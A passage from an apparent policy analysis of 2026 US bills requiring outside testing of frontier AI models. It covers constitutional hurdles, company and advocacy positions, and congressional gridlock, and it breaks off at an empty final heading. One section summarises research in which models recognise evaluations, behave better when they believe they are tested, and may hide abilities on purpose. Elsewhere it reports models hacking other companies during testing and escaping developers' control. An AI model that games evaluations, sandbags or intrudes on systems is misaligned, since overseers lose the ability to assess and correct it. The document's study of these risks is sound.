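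The rules are looser for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the court allowed warrantless inspections of car junkyards because the state had a strong reason for them, needed surprise visits, and limited by statute when and what officers could search. Supporters of testing might argue that frontier AI belongs in this category, but that argument will probably fail. In *Patel*, the court counted only four such industries (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels, even though governments have regulated them for centuries. AI has almost no history of federal regulation.

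S. 2938 has the weakest protections, because it does not say how a developer can contest the energy secretary's requests. If a company refused a request and a court took 60 days to rule against it, the company would owe at least $60 million, based on the minimum fine of $1 million a day. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that penalties cannot be so heavy that they deter companies from challenging a law.

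Congress could easily fix this by letting a developer ask a judge to narrow a request and pausing the fine until the judge rules. The FRONTIER Act limits an IVO's access to what is "reasonably necessary" and lets the developer impose security rules. It too lacks a procedure for contesting a request, but the attorney general would have to sue to collect a penalty, and the developer could object then.

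### When testing takes a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get permission to sell pesticides, and the agency wanted to use and disclose some of it. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each study. It could be a taking if the law guaranteed confidentiality, but if the law gave notice that the agency might disclose the data, Monsanto had accepted that risk in return for permission to sell.

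This seems to favour every testing bill, because developers would know the terms in advance, but *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) complicates the argument. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could grant farmers in exchange for part of their crop. It distinguished Monsanto's case on the ground that raisins are "a healthy snack", not dangerous pesticides. Which case is the closer precedent for a frontier model may therefore depend on how dangerous the model proves in testing.

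If the government tested a model in secret and then deleted its copy, that would probably not be a taking, because the developer would still have its secret. Publishing the weights would destroy their value, and sharing them with a competitor could do nearly as much damage. S. 2938 has no clause on trade secrets, and Warner's NSA bill does not limit what the agency may do with the weights it receives. Existing criminal law reduces the risk of disclosure by forbidding federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The FRONTIER Act goes further by exempting assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests and allowing redactions.

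The usual remedy for a taking is money, so a developer that won a takings claim would not necessarily stop the tests. But compensation for weights that cost billions to produce could exceed the testing agency's entire budget.

### How much Congress can leave to others

Only Congress can make federal law. When it leaves details to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Courts have applied this test leniently since the 1930s, and the Supreme Court kept it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund for affordable phone service, which phone companies pay into at a rate set by the Federal Communications Commission. The Court found that Congress had given the commission enough guidance.

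The FRONTIER Act would easily pass this test because it defines catastrophic risk in deaths and dollars. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Courts want clear authority from Congress before an agency uses a power of such economic importance. The draft appears to provide that authority, and its sponsors would be wise to keep the wording explicit.

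Private assessors face an additional rule. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding wages and hours for others. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company calculated the fund's needs but the commission kept control and made the final decision.

IVOs under the FRONTIER Act look similar. They report and recommend, but only the commerce secretary can issue an emergency order. The MONITOR Act also relies on such bodies, so it will be safe on this point only if the regulator can reject their conclusions. If an IVO's refusal could block a release by itself, a developer would have a strong constitutional case.

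### Fines without a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use an in-house judge to fine someone for fraud. The fund manager George Jarkesy had a right to a jury because courts have always heard fraud claims and the penalty was meant to punish. The court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which lets an agency impose fines for breaches of newer duties, such as workplace safety rules.

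The Thune–Klobuchar bill is the most open to constitutional challenge, because it let the commerce secretary impose civil penalties directly. A fine for filing no certificate might survive under *Atlas Roofing*, but a fine for filing a false one looks much more like a penalty for fraud. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by requiring the attorney general, or in some cases a state attorney general, to sue to collect the penalty.

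Under one clause, a developer that the government sues or prosecutes for violating a final emergency order could not dispute the order's validity in that case. It would have to challenge the order in a separate proceeding. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), but judges may be less willing to accept it in a peacetime case where a defendant could face ten years in prison.

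### Vague terms and the end of deference

A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulations with civil penalties, partly because companies can hire lawyers and ask the agency for advice. They are stricter when a law could inhibit speech or send people to prison.

Warner's NSA bill is the easiest to challenge as vague, because a company has to guess whether its model "could be modified" to reach a dangerous level. The bill does give companies seven days to fix a violation, which is a good defence because nobody would pay a fine without first receiving a warning. S. 2938 doesn't define its duty to "participate", and its fine starts without a warning.

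Until *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), an agency could often settle such doubts itself, because courts accepted any reasonable reading it gave of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find that Congress deliberately gave an agency room to choose, for example by telling the under secretary to decide whether an IVO's plan is "adequate".

Under *Loper Bright*, a court hearing a dispute over the FRONTIER Act would decide what "imminent" means, but it would still normally respect the secretary's reasonable view of what the model can do. The Supreme Court wrote in *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983) that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

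### Why S. 2938 avoids the legislative veto

Congress has often wanted to give an agency power but keep the right to overrule it. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) limits how it can do this. Immigration law let the attorney general suspend a deportation but allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel the suspension. The attorney general suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation, and the House voted to cancel the suspension. The Supreme Court struck down this one-chamber veto because any action by Congress that changes people's legal rights must pass both chambers and go to the president.

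Under S. 2938, the energy secretary's new definition of a covered model takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which is the full procedure *Chadha* requires. A provision letting the Senate alone veto the definition would have been unconstitutional.

This is settled law, and it leaves Congress other choices. Congress could let a new threshold take effect after 60 days unless both chambers pass a resolution blocking it and the president signs that resolution. This would also satisfy *Chadha*, and the threshold could be updated as algorithms improve, even if Congress did nothing.

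### Why AI is not quite like a drug or an aircraft

The federal government has required a safety review of new drugs since 1938 and has certified aircraft since the 1920s. Congress's power to require approval for products sold across state lines is well established. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a federal appeals court held that even terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to drugs that the Food and Drug Administration has not approved. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed the government to seize mislabelled food supplements before a hearing because one could be held later. That ruling supports a short emergency order against an AI model, at least if the order does not restrict speech.

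The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is the speech question, because a pill acts on the body, while much of a model's danger comes from information that people read. Even in medicine, the government has far more power over a drug than over what a company says about it, as *Sorrell* showed. The comparison works better for an AI agent that operates a bank account or breaks into a computer, since those are actions.

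Drug reviewers also have a clearer standard. A company tests its drug on patients with a particular disease and must provide substantial evidence that the drug works. No comparable test shows whether a general-purpose model is safe enough, and an agency that refuses approval without a consistent standard is more likely to lose in court. Many AI companies also update their models every few weeks, which a drug company cannot do with an approved pill.

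Aircraft certification is a better precedent for private assessors. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court described how the Federal Aviation Administration relied on manufacturers to check their own designs and inspected only part of the work. It ruled that crash victims could not sue the government for approving an unsafe plane. People harmed by an AI model probably could not sue a federal tester for wrongly approving it either. Aviation also shows the risk of relying on manufacturers. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

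## What AI companies, civil-society groups and safety advocates want

In September 2024, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed a House bill that kept federal testing voluntary. Two years later, leaders of all three accepted that outside testing of the most capable models should become mandatory. They disagreed about who should run the tests and whether a bad result should stop a release. Their critics are also divided, and some groups that want strict rules for AI companies distrust the agencies that would enforce them.

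### Where the largest developers stand

| Company | Before 2026 | In 2026 | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside testing (2024), then disclosure rules (2025) | Compulsory independent evaluation | A federal agency, possibly through a court |
| OpenAI | A licensing agency (2023) | Compulsory evaluation by CAISI | The developer |
| Google | Voluntary federal testing (2024) | An industry-funded body, voluntary at first | The body, once testing is compulsory |
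| Microsoft | Licensing (2023) | Clear rules with a moderate touch | Not specified |
| Meta | Few limits on open models (2024) | The voluntary White House accord | The developer |

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argued that frontier AI needs effective outside testing. The federal law Anthropic was promoting in December 2025 was milder and focused on requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their own tests.

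In June 2026 the company went much further. Its proposed framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to bring in an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk reports, test its most capable models and publish a review. The requirement would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

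Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The company's document is more cautious and lists several options. Under one, the agency could act only on listed failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own view of the danger. That would protect developers from a hostile official. But if NSA staff found a danger that a competent evaluator had missed, the agency would have no grounds to act.

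OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but by June 2026 he was urging Congress to fund testing without requiring approvals, as The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but would still decide whether to release the model. The requirement would start only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", which could take years at its present budget. OpenAI did not say who should decide when CAISI was ready.

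By 9 September OpenAI sounded more urgent. Chris Lehane (2026), who runs its global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the United States needed "more than voluntary commitments" and that Congress should act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support, but kept the blueprint's position on who decides.

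Google's leaders prefer a body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. Hassabis wants independent experts to hold most of the board's seats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described a similar body in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026) and would leave less capable systems to existing law. Within three days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing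 a similar plan, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note. If such a body could keep a model off the market, a federal agency would need the final say, for the same constitutional reasons that apply to IVOs.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, once supported stronger federal oversight than he does now. In September 2023 he called the Hawley–Blumenthal licensing framework "a strong and positive step" in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023). GeekWire reported that he compared precautions for high-risk AI to the safety brakes in lifts. In July 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that the government lacked the tools it needed. He said it should avoid being heavy-handed but "have enough of a touch" to do its job, a position compatible with almost every bill in Congress.

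Meta has mostly defended open models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a July 2024 essay that closed models would still reach China, because spies can steal the weights, and that closing them would mainly shut out start-ups and universities. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

### Delay, leaks and open models

In January 2026, the software trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, supported a federal requirement that frontier developers write a safety framework and disclose information about it, in return for preemption of state laws on the same subject (BSA, 2026). In July, it asked the Senate Commerce Committee for protections that target "material national security risks" without burdening less advanced models. Neither position would require the government to test AI models.

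Some investors have opposed any mandate. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that companies of every size should build AI as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers for open-source AI. He regarded a Chinese lead in AI as the greater danger.

Companies that accept testing still worry about delay. OpenAI's blueprint would hold CAISI to a deadline and let developers release updates without a new evaluation unless the updates crossed a set threshold. Warner's NSA bill does not clearly allow such releases. Companies also worry about leaks. Anthropic would forbid evaluators to copy or keep confidential information, and would require anyone handling a version of a model that lacks its safeguards to protect it in proportion to the potential damage.

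The developers disagree most sharply about open weights. Lehane warned that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost, control and speed. Hassabis would test every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. He told Axios that within 18 months open models could have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological ones. Hassabis has the better argument on testing before release, because nobody can recall published weights. But the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a capability test would leave alone most of the models Lehane describes.

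### The coalition letter of 16 September

The clearest joint statement from safety advocates is the letter to Thune and Schumer that Americans for Responsible Innovation published. Twenty organisations signed it, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, along with Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They made three demands:

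- The government, and not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluation should be mandatory and transparent, and should cover models in internal use.
- Federal law should be a floor that states may exceed.

The signatories did not endorse a bill, name an agency or ask that every release require prior approval. This vagueness helped them agree, but it also means senators could satisfy the first two demands with anything from Warner's safety board to Schiff's licences.

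The third demand, which concerns whether federal law should preempt state laws, separates the coalition from most of the industry. OpenAI wants federal law to displace state laws on the same frontier risks, arguing that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access. That is a good reason for federal testing, but not for stopping states from adding to it. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposals, and then only for the functions those rules covered. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption in the June draft of the Great American AI Act a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states also opposed it.

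The safety groups are willing to accept partial progress. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the September letter, but in February it had urged Congress to pass the Young–Cantwell bill, which keeps testing voluntary (Office of Senator Young, 2026). Encode's Nathan Calvin called the FRONTIER Act "meaningfully better" than the draft it grew out of.

### Groups that want a halt

Other advocates think testing cannot make superintelligence safe. MIRI wants an international agreement to stop its development, and the campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and the public strongly supports it.

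Advocates of a halt argue that a test can reveal a danger without showing how to remove it. If every developer's next model failed, companies would be under great pressure to patch the failure and carry on. A sufficiently capable model might also do harm during testing. But a halt would need China's agreement and a way to check compliance, while Congress can act alone to require testing.

Many supporters of a halt also back testing. MIRI praised the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, signed the September letter as an individual. The companies have also moved closer to those calling for a halt. OpenAI wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and the body Hassabis proposed could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. AI stocks fell worldwide on 14 September after the leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development,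 according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.

### Secrecy and present harms

A week before the coalition wrote to the Senate, 28 organisations sent President Trump a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking him to release the secret framework for reviewing models. The signatories included the Center for Democracy and Technology, Public Citizen, and Restore The Fourth, which campaigns against government surveillance, along with the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. They objected that the government was getting priority access to powerful models, and the power to restrict public access to them, under secret rules. They accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret.

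Only eight groups signed both letters. Several civil-liberties organisations asked for open rules but did not join the call for compulsory ones. A testing mandate with published standards and only a supporting role for intelligence agencies would be more likely to win their support than either of the NSA bills.

Consumer and labour groups complain that testing whether AI can help someone make biological weapons does not protect workers from being fired by an algorithm. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called in its October 2025 AI agenda for stronger bargaining rights and limits on harmful uses of AI at work. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal policy, Biometric Update reported. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that states had done far more on child safety and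 consumer protection than the June draft would.

A testing agency would cost little by federal standards, so Congress could easily fund one and also regulate hiring software. These goals conflict when members of Congress offer to block state laws on present harms in exchange for federal rules on catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption reduces this conflict because states could still regulate how people use AI.

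### Think tanks and private assessment

The Foundation for American Innovation attacked the plan to send model weights to the Energy Department and in April 2026 was content with voluntary agreements. After the FRONTIER Act came out in July, Daniel King, a research fellow at the foundation, called it the most promising proposal to date and wrote that the lack of any federal requirement "cannot go on." King likes the bill because it leaves technical standards to licensed private assessors, who can change them faster than Congress. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed that private regulators compete to meet goals set by the government.

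King expects competition to improve the assessors' work, because no developer will want one known to be slow or incompetent. But Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, has warned that developers may also avoid assessors known to be strict. Anthropic's framework suggests having an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that they still have a reason to do good work but no incentive to please the client.

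Bullock also argues for passing a law even if the current commerce secretary would enforce it half-heartedly. If AI turns out to be as dangerous as some people fear, only the federal government could manage it, and an agency needs years to build the necessary expertise. An office set up in 2027 would therefore be useful by 2030, even if it started out weak.

### Can test results carry legal weight?

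In June, the Institute for Security and Technology commented on OpenAI's blueprint. The institute's main objection was that the most important duties, including risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on measurement methods and assessors that do not yet exist. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", and OpenAI admits that nobody can reliably measure how much AI is speeding up its own development.

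Models can also recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Later models are probably better at recognising tests.

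AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to deceive its users or hide its actions. In their tests, the rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

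Rare failures would be hard to find even if models couldn't recognise tests. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, testers who run 1,000 sessions have a 90% chance of missing it. They need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognises four tests out of five and behaves well in those, they need about 150,000 sessions, which a popular model might have in an hour.

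Supporters of mandatory testing have a good reply to the objection that a model may know it is being tested, at least for tests of ability. A model that writes a working exploit has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. A model could still fail on purpose, but testers who have the weights can train it briefly on similar tasks, which often brings out an ability it was hiding. This is one of the better arguments for giving testers the weights.

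The reply is much weaker for tests of a model's intentions, so the law should treat good and bad results differently. A bad result is strong enough evidence to justify a restriction, but a good result shows only that the testers found nothing. A regulator who treats a pass as proof of safety will sometimes be wrong, and Hassabis's market-entry test might encourage that mistake. Incident reports and monitoring during real use would catch some of what the tests miss.

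### Would a mandate protect the largest companies?

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen accused some AI executives of seeking rules that would create a cartel and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. The economic argument is plausible. If an outside evaluation costs $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the evaluation, while one with $10 million would spend half. Large companies can also hire former officials and influence the standards, especially if the industry funds the body that writes them, as it would under Google's plan.

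Supporters answer that the expensive duties would apply only to the largest companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, most AI firms would have no duties. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would protect competition but leave a gap in safety, because they would exempt a start-up that had spent $400 million over three years, even if it trained a very large model.

The criticism is more justified for bills without these limits, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's. Congress could spare small firms that adapt published models by putting the duty on whoever trained the original model, unless the adaptation made it much more dangerous.

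The present system may favour large companies even more than a mandate would. The signatories of the 9 September letter feared that a framework shared only with the biggest developers would entrench those developers' models. Smith has complained about the same secrecy, although his company, Microsoft, can at least call the commerce secretary. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he said, according to The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026).

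### Are voluntary agreements enough?

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the accord of 29 September added promises of internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord also left room for a later federal law. Defenders of this approach can say that it produced results within months, while Congress has passed nothing since 2023.

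In August, after a Meta model hacked another company during testing, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. It rejected "misconfigurations" at testing partners as an excuse. Meta was not among the five developers in the May announcement. The coalition's September letter accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

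These accidents are weaker evidence for a testing mandate than critics suggest, because they happened during tests. A law that required more tests before release without addressing containment could have caused more accidents. They are better evidence for prompt reporting and for the coalition's demand that independent evaluators examine internal use.

The June export controls also raise doubts about how voluntary the agreements are. Fortune observed that officials had shown they would use such controls when a company declined to cooperate.

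The companies would have to pay for compulsory tests, but they would also gain from a law requiring them, so their change of mind is weaker evidence than it looks that voluntary agreements are not enough. OpenAI would like relief from differing state laws. Anthropic lost two products overnight and spent two and a half weeks in June negotiating the return of its most powerful models, with no established procedure to follow. It has good reason to want a law with deadlines and judicial review, whether or not it expects the law to make its models safer.

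## Why Congress has not passed a testing mandate

By early December 2026, neither chamber had held a floor vote on a bill to require testing of frontier AI models. The table shows how far each proposal got, with Obernolte's voluntary CAISI bill in the last row for comparison.

| Bill | Furthest stage |
|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar (2023) | Senate committee approved it in July 2024; expired |
| Romney (2024) | Introduced 15 days before it expired |
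| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | Introduced; no committee vote |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Discussion draft |
| Warner's NSA bill (July 2026) | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Introduced; Trahan published revisions in November |
| American AI Security Act (September 2026) | Introduced |
| Warner's board bill (September 2026) | Introduced; Cruz blocked a request for unanimous consent |
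| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar plan (September 2026) | Private negotiations |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Announced |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Discussion draft |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill (June 2026, voluntary) | House committee approved it 29 to 0 |

The only testing mandate to clear a committee would have let companies certify themselves. It failed under a Democratic president and a Democratic Senate, while later proposals stalled under a Republican president and Republican majorities in both chambers. Opposition from one party or one president therefore only partly explains why Congress has not passed a mandate.

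### The odds against any bill

Most bills fail, whatever their subject. The 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025, enacted 274 laws out of more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, or less than 2%. If each of the seven mandates that members introduced before December 2026 had an average bill's chance of passing, independent of the others, the chance that all seven would fail was about 89%.

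But some of these bills had unusual advantages. Since January 2025, Thune has decided which bills reach the Senate floor, and his earlier AI bill had already cleared a committee. The base rate is enough to explain the failure of Warner's NSA bill, but it explains much less well why Thune, as majority leader, could not get an AI bill as far as a markup.

### Late bills and competing committees

Many of the bills also came late. Romney introduced his with two weeks left in that Congress, and most of the 2026 proposals appeared in June or later. Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible", and that it probably would be in the lame-duck session too.

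The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee for 14 months, and the calendar explains neither that delay nor why the 118th Congress started so late. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, held a series of private meetings on AI with executives and other experts. The meetings led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but no testing law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy "a consequential mistake". Open hearings might have produced bills sooner, although the open hearings of 2026 have not produced a law either.

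Rivalry between committees probably caused some delay, but the evidence is thin. On 29 September, Luján called for a bipartisan Senate committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), which suggests he thought the existing committees were not coordinating well. But no chair is publicly known to have stopped a testing mandate to protect a committee's jurisdiction. Cruz cancelled the markup planned for the summer so he could work on child safety, which is a dispute about priorities within one committee.

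### The bargain over state laws

Many Republicans and companies will accept federal requirements only if federal law overrides state requirements. Many Democrats and safety advocates reject that trade, at least while the proposed federal requirements are weaker than they want.

The dispute became urgent as states passed AI safety laws first. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Some Republicans had tried to stop such laws without offering federal safety rules in return, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot repeal them.

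In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan offered a compromise draft that combined outside audits with a three-year block on many state laws, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between members who wanted to compromise and others who wanted sweeping rules. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

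The sponsors narrowed the block in July, and in September the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of the party's efforts on AI, Roll Call reported. Trahan's November revisions, which would let states keep stronger laws, may win over more Democrats but offer Republicans less.

The Senate's rules make the trade hard to avoid. Ending debate takes 60 votes, and Republicans hold 53 seats in the 119th Congress. A bill that every Republican supported would still need seven Democrats, and one that every Democrat supported would need 13 Republicans.

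Preemption is the best single explanation for the failures of 2026. It does not explain 2024 well, when Cruz attacked the Thune–Klobuchar bill for having mandatory standards at all. It also does not explain why Obernolte's CAISI bill, which contains no general block on state laws and had no opponents in committee, had not become law five months later.

### The president's opposition and the September accord

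On 14 September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Roll Call. The next day Mike Johnson, the House speaker, argued that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China. None of the testing bills then before Congress proposed a moratorium.

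Two weeks later, Trump and Johnson met technology executives at the White House, and Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies. The companies promised that outside auditors would assess their internal controls and report to a board committee (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

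An auditor who checks a company's controls may never test its models, and none of these promises gives the government a model to examine. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as predicting that the companies would be "policing each other". They might, since each would gain from exposing a rival's failures, but a company can see very little of what happens inside a rival's laboratory.

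The accord left room for a later law, and Trump has sounded less hostile to rules since then. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". A law making the accord's audits compulsory might be consistent with both statements, but Schiff's licensing system almost certainly would not be.

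Trump's opposition helps explain why Republican leaders did not hurry in September, and the accord gave them a reason to wait and see whether promises would work. But Thune and Cruz still negotiated with Klobuchar, and Obernolte still sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Congress has not come close enough to passing a testing bill to show whether Trump would veto one.

### Did the June export controls show that existing powers are enough?

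The best evidence for Trump's claim about existing powers is the export-control order that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June. Officials issued it without a new law, a testing agency or a judge's permission, and they got OpenAI to limit its new model just by asking. A president who can do this has more power over releases than most of the bills would give the government.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic took the models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. Export rules also generally exempt information that anyone can download, so they do little once a developer has published a model's weights.

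Export law leaves a bigger gap in what the government can find out. Officials used it to restrict two models they were already worried about, partly because Anthropic had warned them about an earlier one. The law does not require a developer to test a model, report an accident or let officials examine the models it uses internally. For example, controls on released models could not have prevented OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

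Criminal law has a similar weakness. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If a model breaks into another company's servers without being told to, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone at the developer intended it.

Some writers on the left also think existing laws could do more. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why Democrats are panicking when they could just use those laws. That is a good argument for enforcing consumer protection and competition law now, but neither gives the government advance access to a frontier model.

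The episode therefore supports Trump on whether the government can stop some releases, and the bills' sponsors on whether it can learn in time which ones to stop. Republicans who dislike regulation could point out that the administration had acted without Congress, but the affected companies had a new reason to want a statute.

### Lobbying and election money

AI companies have greatly increased their spending on federal lobbying. Disclosure filings show that OpenAI spent about $3 million in 2025, up from $1.76 million the year before, and that Anthropic also spent about $3 million, up from $720,000. Meta spent about $26 million. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they do not show how much the companies spent lobbying on testing bills.

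Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national AI policy instead of separate state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The New York Times reported that month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

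The largest developers were asking for compulsory evaluation by the summer of 2026, so this money did not simply buy opposition to federal testing. The choice of targets suggests that the biggest donors were more worried about state laws. If so, their money mainly made the dispute over preemption harder to settle, because members of Congress on both sides had something to lose by giving way. This is hard to prove, since members rarely admit changing a vote for fear of an attack advertisement.

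### Different dangers

Lawmakers who agree that Congress should act often have different dangers and remedies in mind. Cruz wants a bill about biological and nuclear threats. Kennedy's bill would require a "kill switch" that companies would control, while Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, wants the industry to work out its own rules first and Congress to put some of them into law later.

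These differences spread support across too many bills. Some of the dangers also have nothing to do with testing. A senator whose voters are angry about data centres and electricity bills gains little from a requirement to test whether AI can help people make nerve agents.

Congress could write a bill that covers several AI risks. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists risks ranging from loss of control to effects on labour markets, but it has not had a committee vote. Disagreement about who would have the power to act on these risks seems to be a bigger obstacle than disagreement about which ones matter.

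### Why the shocks of 2026 did not produce a law

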